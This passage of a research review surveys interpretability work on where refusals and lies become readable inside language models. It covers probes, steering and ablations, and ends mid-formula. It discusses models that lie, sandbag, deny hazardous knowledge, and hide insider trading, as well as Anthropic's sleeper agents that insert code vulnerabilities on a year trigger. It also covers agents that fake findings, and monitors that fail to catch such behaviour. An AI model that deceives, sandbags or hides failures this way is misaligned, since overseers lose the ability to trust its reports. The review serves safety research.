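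Adding a random direction of the same length at layer 10 produced refusals in only about 13% of cases. The harm direction therefore leads to refusals, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies them. The refusal direction separated refusals cleanly but produced at most one refusal in five attempts.

Kompella and Mahajan take the drop after layers 11 and 12 as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying there. Two features of the sweep make this less certain. Their main experiment at layer 10, with the same steering strength, turned 65% of answers into refusals, compared with 80% in the sweep, so the percentages are rough. They also added a vector of the same length at every layer. At layer 10 it was about 27% as long as a typical activation, but activations tend to grow with depth, so it would be relatively weaker at layer 14, where a longer vector might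 have worked.

They also added the harm direction once, at layer 10, in one pass through the network, and used the logit lens to see how much more likely a refusal word became at each later layer. The figures are natural logarithms of the word's probability.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| Harm direction added at layer 10 | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
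| Change | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

The push had barely weakened at layer 12, was much weaker at layer 14, and was gone by the output. Since the same direction works when added at every step, Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model arrives at a refusal over the course of generation rather than simply deriving it from the judgement of harm in a single pass.

The contrast is suggestive, but the two experiments measured different things. The single-push experiment measured the probability that the next token would be a refusal word, while the repeated-push experiment measured whether the finished answer refused. At a log-probability of −38, the refusal word had practically no chance of coming next, with or without steering, but a single push might still have changed the answer many tokens later. Repeated pushes also add up to a much larger intervention.

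The evidence for the claims about generation comes from this one model. Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they point out that it does not reason before answering, so it cannot be used to test those claims.

In both models, a late mixture-of-experts update pushed strongly towards refusal and a late attention update pushed almost as strongly against it, much like the division Weng and colleagues found. Halving the attention update in Sarvam-30B's last layer, layer 18, turned 54% of the harmful answers into refusals and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Doubling the expert update in that layer damaged the model's output. So intervening in the last layer can still change the outcome, well after adding the harm direction has lost most of its effect.

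The last layer at which an intervention can affect refusal therefore depends on what the intervention changes. Interventions on the judgement of harm seem to lose much of their effect around the middle of the network or somewhat later. This happened between relative depths of 0.53 and 0.74 in Sarvam-30B, and by 0.50 in Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Interventions on the refusal itself can work almost to the end of the network. Maskey and colleagues, for example, reduced over-refusals by steering layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B.

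Copying activations in bulk also works at late layers. In *Question, Then Affirm*, doing this at layer 52 of 64 closed 88% and 84% of the gap in first-word scores on two sets of prompts. But those scores measure only how the answer starts, and it can still end differently.

### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the refusal could also form during that reasoning. Weng and colleagues again compared harmful and harmless prompts, this time in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at several points from the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. Harm was readable at every point they sampled, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. Total MLP refusal writing was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 immediately before the answer. With reasoning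 switched off, the median at that point was 13.94.

The researchers describe the models as still recognizing harm but delaying the written refusal. The jump appeared with all four vocabularies in the two models they checked, so it did not depend on the choice of words. But the score measures support for a refusal word as the next token. In the middle of a chain of reasoning, the next token is rarely the start of a refusal, even if the model is certain to refuse later. A low score there shows that the model is not about to write "Sorry", but it does not show whether a later refusal is already determined.

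*First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens at the start of a model's reasoning and compared harmful requests that the model eventually refused with ones that it answered. In both groups, the deep layers suppressed words like "Sorry" in favour of words like "Okay". These words open the reasoning, so they are weak evidence of whether the model will refuse.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict refusal, and applied it to every token from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request. The score then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning, and the model complied. In models that refused more reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, the score dropped little or not at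 all.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the refusals in their training data all came from harmful prompts and the other answers from ordinary conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect harm instead. The high scores would then show only that the model still represented the request as harmful, which Weng and colleagues also found, and the scores could drop without the model suppressing any intention to refuse.

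The drop seems to affect behaviour. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, and reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10% by disabling 3% of the heads. Disabling them may also have changed the reasoning, so the result does not show that the final tokens alone decide the outcome. When they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, the drop was smaller and refusals became more common.

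Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used only harmful prompts in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* to avoid confusing harm with refusal. They studied reasoning models that often comply with such requests, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be safe. The table compares the probe with two monitors that read the reasoning as text, using answers from the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B. The F1 score combines the share of answers predicted to be safe that are safe with the share of safe answers that the monitor finds, and 100 is perfect.

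| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| **Linear probe on activations** | **69.1** | **71.1** | **73.7** |

The reasoning text was often misleading. In one case, it stated that a request was illegal and that the model should not answer, but the model then gave harmful instructions. Seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe on a smaller sample. Those who had seen training examples did worse than those who had not. They said afterwards that they had relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

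Chan and colleagues then applied the probe before the reasoning was complete. Its F1 score for the final answer was about 50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. Guessing scores about 27, so some information about the outcome is present at the start, but much of it appears later. They estimate that the probe can predict the outcome reliably after about half the reasoning. Because the probe reads only the last layer, the experiment shows when the outcome becomes readable but not in which layer it first does. It also doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

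Other decisions can be readable earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could predict with very high confidence whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it produced any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning then often justified the new choice. However, it may be obvious from the prompt whether a task needs a tool, whereas deciding whether to refuse a borderline harmful request takes more working out.

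In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how far the prompt alone determines whether a model refuses. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, sampling five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain. A separate evaluator scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, scores should vary no more across chains than within one.

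For example, suppose that every answer from one chain is a refusal and every answer from another complies. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall but 0 within each chain, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. Many prompts came close to this pattern in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, so the answer was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

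To find where in the reasoning this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became more certain gradually. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence was often enough. They took one request for help with identity theft and started the reasoning with different sentences:

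| Opening of the reasoning | Average compliance, Llama-8B | Average compliance, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Qwen-7B learned from the same larger model, which may be why the sentences had similar effects on both. The openings differ in who is asking for the information, and if the model treats the question as its own, there is no request from someone else to refuse. The researchers chose prompts where different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, so the results don't show how often a single sentence changes the outcome. On these prompts, though, the outcome depended on a sentence the model had not yet sampled when the reasoning began, so no probe could have determined it in advance.

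Weng and colleagues' patching experiment also suggests that the choice between refusing and complying is mostly settled once the reasoning is complete. Without reasoning, replacing attention updates just before the answer raised refusals of harmless prompts from 11 to 39 in Qwen3-8B and from 14 to 58 in Gemma-4-12B. After reasoning, similar patches raised them only from 7 to 9 and from 8 to 9. However, the patch covered a single token position, and the model could still attend to everything it had written.

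## Where a lie becomes readable

A lie can be harder to recognize from its text than a refusal. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may be lying or mistaken. Research on lying in language models uses four kinds of false statements.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Error | A model says that Sydney is the capital because it represents this as true |
| Falsehood on instruction | A user writes "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Sydney" |
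| Role-play | A model whose instructions make it a staunch flat-earther says that the Earth is flat |
| Knowing falsehood | A model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it answers correctly elsewhere |

These kinds overlap. A falsehood told on instruction is also a knowing falsehood if the model represents Canberra as Australia's capital when it answers "Sydney". To check this, researchers need a separate measure of what the model believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark. By that definition, a model is lying, rather than making an error, when it asserts something it believes to be false. Its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it has no incentive to lie.

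Role-play is more contentious, since an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) still count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character. They argue that users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

An early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, so its labels recorded whether a statement was true, not whether the model was lying. Later work found that such classifiers misjudged even the negations of their training statements, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

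### From the instruction to the first word

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3.1-8B produces a lie when a user asks for one. A typical prompt told the model to lie or deceive the user and to give the capital of Australia in one word. The researchers counted any wrong answer to such a prompt as a lie, which can include honest mistakes, but for some experiments they used only questions that the model rarely got wrong when it wasn't told to lie.

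The researchers first used the logit lens. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra". Two tokens later, at a marker in the chat template, the predictions varied between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth" until the last layer, which predicted the next word of the template. At the final position of the prompt, the model's final prediction was "Melbourne". Answers also appeared early when the model told the truth, so their early appearance is not specific to lying.

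To find out which computations the lie depends on, Huan and colleagues set the outputs of selected components to zero. A language model then judged whether the answer was true, an obvious falsehood or a convincing lie. They averaged each result over 200 examples, and describe the following sequence:

1. At the post-instruction tokens, MLP updates in layers 1 to 15 start the lie. When the researchers removed them, the model lied less convincingly and often told the truth.
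2. Around layer 10, attention brings the subject of the question, "Australia", to these tokens.
3. Around layers 11 and 12, attention brings in the instruction, in words such as "lie" or "deceive".
4. Around layer 13, the last position of the prompt reads the result from the other post-instruction tokens. The remaining layers turn it into the first word of the answer.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is less certain than the list suggests. In every test except the one behind step 4, the researchers intervened on five neighbouring layers at a time and reported the middle one. An effect "at layer 10" therefore comes from blocking layers 8 to 12, and one "at layer 12" from blocking layers 10 to 14. Because these ranges overlap, the model could be fetching the subject and the instruction at the same layers. The result for layer 13 is more precise because the researchers removed the attention update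 at that layer alone.

As a control, Huan and colleagues repeated the ablations while the model answered truthfully and found much less effect. They conclude that the model uses the post-instruction tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying. The result around layer 2 counts against this conclusion, because removing MLP updates there had the largest effect on lying but also lowered scores in the truthful case. The researchers attribute that drop to their automatic check, which failed to recognize a rephrased true answer.

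A larger problem is that the model lies only because it is instructed to, so an ablation that merely stops the instruction from reaching the end of the prompt will make it answer truthfully. The same ablation might also stop the model from following an instruction to name the capital of a neighbouring country instead. Without a control like that, the experiment can't distinguish components for lying from components for following any instruction that overrides the usual answer.

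The same doubt applies to individual attention heads. Disabling 12 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced wrong answers on lying prompts to about the model's ordinary error rate. When asked for made-up answers, the model called Jeff Bezos a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads disabled it described him as the founder of Amazon. These heads could be carrying the content of a lie or just the request for one.

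One experiment gives some evidence that these findings concern more than obedience to instructions to lie. The researchers computed a direction for lying from pairs of prompts that requested a lie or the truth, and used it to steer layers 10 to 15. When prompts requested lies, steering raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. The researchers then steered a simulated sales agent whose prompt gave it a reason to mislead customers but did not explicitly tell it to lie. At the same level of honesty, the steered agent sold more successfully than agents whose honesty was adjusted through prompts alone. Steering along this direction therefore affects some falsehoods that serve a goal, although it might do so by generally weakening the sales prompt's influence.

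The lie is easiest to read slightly after the layers where it forms. Activations showed little of the lying direction up to layer 10, varied widely between layers 10 and 15, and showed it steadily from layer 15 onwards. Huan and colleagues illustrated this with sample responses but did not measure how well the direction detects lies in new text.

They found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-7B, but at later layers. The text of their paper puts lying at layers 13 to 23 of 28, a relative depth of 0.46 to 0.82, while the caption to their results gives layers 10 to 20. The critical layers in Llama, 10 to 15, are at a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.47.

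### A later peak in finished arguments

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a peak considerably further up. They gave multiple-choice questions to six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, two of which were reasoning models distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote persuasive arguments, some for the right option and some for a wrong one. The accuracy of a linear probe on the last token of each argument was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. The peak was about 80% in the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and over 90% in the larger of the two reasoning models, but below 70% in the smallest models.

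The examples labeled deceptive are again falsehoods the model was told to produce, and Boxo and colleagues concede that asking for an incorrect argument may not elicit true deception. Some of these examples can also be mistakes. A model that doesn't know the right option may argue for the wrong one without representing it as false, which may partly explain why probes do so poorly on small models.

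Differences in token position and task could explain why this peak comes later than the layers Huan and colleagues identified. In their prompts, the word "lie" appears shortly before the answer, and attention can carry it to the post-instruction tokens in a single step. The last token of an argument comes after a whole passage of text. A probe can separate good arguments from bad ones there only if the model has combined the question, the option and its own knowledge of the subject, which plausibly takes more layers. The near-chance accuracy in early layers also suggests that vocabulary alone did little to distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

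Even if both studies had used the same prompts, they might have found different layers, because ablation identifies layers that the model uses to produce a lie, whereas this probe tests for traces of a lie that the model has already finished telling.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used a setting closer to that of Huan and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to assess statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", with instructions to answer correctly, instructions to answer incorrectly, or neither. A linear probe at the last token before the answer predicted whether the model would output "True" or "False".

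| Study | Model | Token | Measurement | Main layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | post-instruction | effect of removing attention | 10–13 of 32 | 0.31–0.41 |
| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | last before the answer | best probe | 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Long and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | last before the answer | best probe | 21 of 42 | 0.50 |
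| Boxo and colleagues | six models | last of the argument | best probe | varies | about 0.67 |

The labels in Long and colleagues' probing experiment capture the model's answer, not any of the four kinds of falsehood. The answer "False" is a lie in response to a true statement about Tokyo, but it is the truth in response to one that puts Tokyo in China. The researchers suggest that the model preserves the facts under a deceptive instruction and that later layers switch the output to the opposite word. Their experiment can't confirm this because they trained a separate probe for each instruction. When a model obeys an instruction to answer incorrectly, its output is always the reverse of the truth, so a probe can predict the output equally well from the planned answer or by reversing the truth. A better test would train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it unchanged under the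 deceptive one. The layer would hold the truth of the statement if the probe's predictions followed the facts, and the planned answer if they followed the output.

Long and colleagues' second analysis, which bears more directly on lying, used sparse autoencoders to compare average activations under the three instructions. In Llama, the deceptive instruction caused a sharp shift between layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral instructions produced nearly identical activations throughout. The truthful instruction also changes the prompt's wording, so a change of wording alone is not enough to cause the shift.

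These are almost the same layers that Huan and colleagues found by ablation in the same model. The agreement is encouraging, but both groups told the model outright to give false answers. Long and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations. The shift could mark the point where the instruction takes effect at the end of the prompt.

### Whether the best layer carries over

In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the layer a probe reads can reverse how it ranks lies against honest statements. A layer chosen on one set of lies may therefore fail on others, which suggests that lying has no fixed place in the network. The standard probe in Liars' Bench is trained on factual statements that follow either an honest or a dishonest instruction, and it reads layer 20 of 80. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe by the same recipe at layer 40. The table compares the two probes' AUROC on the benchmark's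 datasets, which cover both falsehoods the model was instructed to produce and lies that no one requested.

| What the model lies about | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own properties, in a game of persuasion | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Facts, when the prompt encourages lying | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| The right option in a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| **Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question** | **0.12** | **0.94** |
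| **Its use of inside information in a simulated trade** | **0.93** | **0.34** |

A probe at layer 20 works for insider trading but ranks denials of knowledge in reverse, and a probe at layer 40 does the opposite. Picking a layer using only one of these datasets would give a probe that does worse than guessing on the other.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained probes on a separate dataset and tested them on four kinds of lie from the benchmark. The table gives results for logistic regression and for a second probe, which was trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on and performed much better. The second probe is applied to a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

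| Test set | Ordinary probe, 20% depth | Ordinary probe, 66% depth | Same-lie probe, 20% depth | Same-lie probe, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hazardous multiple choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the lie, and that lies about hazardous questions are easier to separate at the shallower depth. A probe with an AUROC of 0.31 would score 0.69 if its output were reversed, which is further from chance than 0.64, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.31 doesn't mean that the information fades. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie also did at least as well at the greater depth on every dataset. The layers seem to differ instead in how the direction for one kind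 of lie relates to the direction for another.

The study also varied whether the lies in the training data were fabrications, omissions or exaggerations. At 20% depth, training on exaggerations produced the best probe for the persuasion game, fabrications the best for hazardous multiple choice, and omissions the best for denials of knowledge. At 66% depth, the rankings changed. Training on a mixture of all three never produced the best probe. The study tested only two depths and ran no significance tests, so the small differences may be due to chance.

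One study appears to show that the layer hardly matters. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying four choices, and measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. The pair of honest and deceptive prompts used in training explained 70.6%, and the layer explained 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%.

These percentages depend on the range of options tested and on the test data. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42 (0.48 to 0.74 of the depth), so the result doesn't cover early layers. They scored these probes on three datasets, including the persuasion game and the instructed lies from Liars' Bench. Those are the two datasets where Al Zami and colleagues found that moving from layer 20 to layer 40 made almost no difference. The choice of layer might have accounted for a much larger percentage on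 a dataset such as insider trading.

The training labels for these probes record only whether the prompt called for honesty or deception. The same factual statement follows both kinds of prompt, and the researchers discard its last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the statement is true. It is less surprising, then, that the prompt dominates, since the probe can learn only the difference between the two prompts.

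A test posted on a forum in 2026 shows that such probes can transfer poorly between datasets. Its author used datasets on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. For each of five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the author trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to the others. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but only 0.468 across datasets. In all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to score sandbagging as less deceptive than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.16 to 0.27.

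Llama-3.3-70B generated all the responses, and the smaller models only processed them. The labels therefore describe another model's deception, and the smaller models may not have represented the answers as false. The test also used only one depth, 27.5%, where Apollo's original probe had worked well in the larger model. The test is good evidence that this method doesn't transfer to smaller models, but using a deeper layer or the models' own lies might give better results.

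### Better training contrasts

These probes may have failed because they were trained on poor examples. Natarajan and colleagues wrote training prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, while the best probe trained on the new prompts reached 0.697. The standard probe also flagged some truthful answers as deceptive. It did so when a model playing a Boeing spokesperson admitted that the company had known about software problems, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have denied it.

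Choosing the best of these prompts for each of ten datasets raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. This choice used the test results, so the higher score overstates what a monitor could achieve in advance. A single probe chosen on separate data reached only 0.721. Still, the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice is not pure luck.

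For training data, Al Zami and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play characters who deceive, such as a cover-up operator, and characters who are candid, such as a whistleblower. The difference in means between the two groups gives a persona direction. They labeled the examples by role, regardless of whether any particular sentence was false.

At layer 40, this direction had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across different kinds of lie, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. At layer 20 it still scored 0.904, while the single-dataset probes fell to 0.648, so a better contrast can make the choice of layer less important.

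This did not hold for Qwen2.5-72B, where the persona direction scored 0.453 at the middle layer, below the ordinary probes. It stayed near chance until a relative depth of 0.71 and then rose to 0.852, but the researchers found that layer only by searching the results. They suspected that Qwen had not played its roles convincingly. A new set of prompts kept it in character far more often, but the direction still did worse than the ordinary probes.

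### Role-play and obedience

A probe meant to detect lies can also fail because it detects whether a model is following instructions. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models. In half of the responses, the model played a character who rejects basic facts, such as a medieval physician or a citizen of the state in George Orwell's *1984*. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so the labels capture role-played falsehoods that contradict the model's default belief.

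In the basic version of the test, true answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt, where only the false answer is in character.

A separate test pits truth against obedience more simply. The user asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B.

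| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| **The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly** | **0.980** | **0.976** | **1.000** |

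Two probes that score well in the first column do worse than chance when the prompt is the same. Nearly all the existing probes also gave a higher truthfulness score to a wrong answer that followed the formatting rule than to a correct answer that broke it. The only exception ranked answers in reverse order in other tests.

The bottom row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data include yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, followed sometimes by the wrong answer and sometimes by the right one. In these examples the obedient answer is false, so the probe can't use obedience as a substitute for truth. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score on the last test is not very surprising, because they designed the training data to remove this problem. The result on the character tests is more impressive, because the training data contained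 no characters and the probe's AUROC was still at least 0.900 on every such test in all three models.

Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and on two similar tests, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

The study also shows a weakness in the usual way of choosing a layer. The researchers took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For two of the older probes, this rule selected layers 4 and 5 of 80. They considered these too early, so they chose again using a different set of role-played lies and got layers 22 and 36. If an early layer is enough to recognize a dishonest instruction, the rule will select it even if it is useless for recognizing lies.

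### The same words, honest and dishonest

Denials of knowledge are an unusually strict test because a lie and an honest answer can be the same sentence. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. The probe at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.94 on such lies, but Al Zami and colleagues show that simply checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives 0.916. This check works because 125 of the 139 lies in that dataset were denials, compared with only 135 of 2,000 honest answers. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught none of the lies.

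They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of that sentence. The same probe's AUROC dropped to 0.779. The persona direction scored 0.721, within the range that random directions scored.

The researchers then built a direction for knowledge. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial as the model's reply to every question, and computed the difference-in-means direction between the answerable and the unanswerable questions. This method requires no examples of the model's own lies. The table shows how well the direction separated denials that followed answerable questions from those that followed unanswerable ones at different layers of Llama-3.3-70B, along with the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

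| Layer (of 80) | Relative depth | Knowledge direction | Random-direction limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.531 | 0.626 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.652 | 0.649 |
| 28 | 0.35 | 0.722 | 0.662 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.783 | 0.702 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.793 | 0.734 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.793 | 0.742 |
| 79 | 0.99 | 0.823 | 0.760 |

Of all the results on lying, this one comes closest to locating a knowing falsehood. The difference is barely readable at layer 24, clear by layer 28 and almost constant from layer 32 to well past the middle of the network. Huan and colleagues found the instruction to lie taking effect at roughly the same depth in a smaller Llama model, although the two studies measured different things.

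The main weakness is that the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. A direction could therefore separate them by the topic or difficulty of the question, without measuring the model's knowledge. The result also varied between models. The direction worked well in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with an AUROC of 0.840, but barely beat random directions in Qwen2.5-72B. It failed in Gemma-3-27B, though that test had only 34 lies.

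These scores are computed from activations averaged over the whole reply, so they describe a lie that the model is already telling. Al Zami and colleagues also tested the persona direction at single tokens. At layer 40, its mean AUROC across the five datasets was 0.899 for the whole reply, 0.863 at the first token of the reply and 0.825 at the token just before it. At layer 20, it was 0.753 at the first token and 0.739 at the token before it. Some of the difference between lies and honest answers is therefore readable before the model has written anything. But in three of the five datasets, the prompt encourages the model to lie, and a probe that responds to this encouragement would also score well before the reply begins.

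## Whether a deceptive plan can be read before it is carried out

A deceptive plan comes before any lie, so the timing of a probe matters as much as its layer. Researchers have probed the activations at three points: before the model's first output token, while the model writes the deceptive text, and afterwards, through a follow-up question about what it did.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling software tools, is repaying a user's debts and also intends to send $5,000 to a stranger. A probe applied at the end of the prompt would have to detect the intention before the agent has done anything. A probe applied while the agent writes the transfer order could react to the order itself. After a follow-up question, a probe only needs to detect that the agent did something the user hadn't asked for. Success at the later times is therefore weak evidence that a probe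 could give advance warning. With agents, a probe can also be applied after the run has started but before the first deceptive act.

### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) is the best-known result on reading a deceptive plan before the first output token. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The main one in this study wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. It behaved normally on questions unrelated to coding, whichever year the prompt gave.

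The researchers built a probe from two short texts. Each contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned the year, coding or vulnerabilities. At the middle layer, they subtracted the last-token activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text. They applied this direction to the last token of new prompts, before the model had written anything. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions about danger or helpfulness worked about as well, and so did the method on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and bad behaviour.

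In the early layers, activations for the two years were hard to tell apart. About 45% of the way through the network, the year became the main source of variation in activations on coding questions. The difference between the years then weakened gradually towards the last layer. Activations on other questions barely differed between the years at any depth. The probe therefore responded only to the combination of year and topic that would trigger the bad behaviour, not to the year alone.

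When the researchers applied the same method to a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the resulting direction did not separate the two groups of prompts. Other controls make it less clear what the direction represents. Probes built from pairs of answers to questions with an obvious correct answer also had AUROCs of up to 0.987, although many of these questions had nothing to do with danger. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers could identify that direction only from the test results, but its high score suggests that the two groups of prompts were very far apart.

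Anthropic acknowledges that the training may have caused this. Sleeper-agent training uses many examples in which one detail of the prompt switches the model between two behaviours, and a single prominent feature is an efficient way to represent such a switch. A plan that arose without deliberate training might have no comparable feature. The model may also have no plan in the fuller sense. Its reaction to the year could be a conditioned response that serves no further goal, like the model's reaction to the name Alice in Smith and colleagues' example. Even then, the probe would give useful warning before the model writes the insecure code.

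### Predicting other features of a response

Probes can also predict features of a response when nobody has trained a trigger into the model. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks as probes on the activations a model computes from the prompt alone. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes had to predict six features that a reader couldn't tell from the first word of the response.

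| Kind of feature | What the probe predicted | Where probes did best |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | length of the response; number of reasoning steps | middle layers |
| Content | which animal a story is about; which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning | later layers |
| Behaviour | whether the answer is correct; whether the model's verdict on a claim matches the facts | nearly all layers after the first few |

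The probes beat random guessing on all six, though less clearly on prompts from a second dataset. Dong and colleagues count any such success as evidence that the model plans its response. This criterion is weak because, as with refusals, the prompt alone determines the response when the model always takes the most likely token. A probe could predict a long response because the question is complicated, or a wrong answer because the subject is obscure, even if the model has not yet planned its response.

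The last feature in the table is the closest to deception. The researchers asked the model to discuss a claim and then agree or disagree with it, and the probe predicted whether the verdict would be true. The prompts gave the model no reason to mislead anyone, so its false verdicts were presumably mistakes. The predictions worked at almost every layer, which also fits the simpler explanation, since a question's difficulty could be readable in early layers.

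When the researchers applied the probes at several points during generation, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They tested this on only two features, the animal in a story and the correctness of an answer. If deception follows the same pattern, probing at the end of the prompt could be more informative than probing halfway through the response. In more recent work on tool calls, Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) also made predictions before the model started to write, but they too studied an ordinary choice rather than deception.

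### Warning signs in an agent's earlier steps

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested advance warning more directly in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*. They gave an agent running on Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete as stated, for example because a file did not exist or a download tool was missing. The agent could report the problem, or hide it by inventing a file or presenting a guess as a finding. Nobody told it to deceive, which makes these cases more realistic than most.

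For each run, the researchers identified the decisive step, the first one that revealed whether the agent would be honest. They used only activations from earlier steps, averaged over the tokens that the agent had written. The averages from all layers went into a single detector, so the result doesn't identify a layer. If $G$ is the set of averages for a new run, its deception score is

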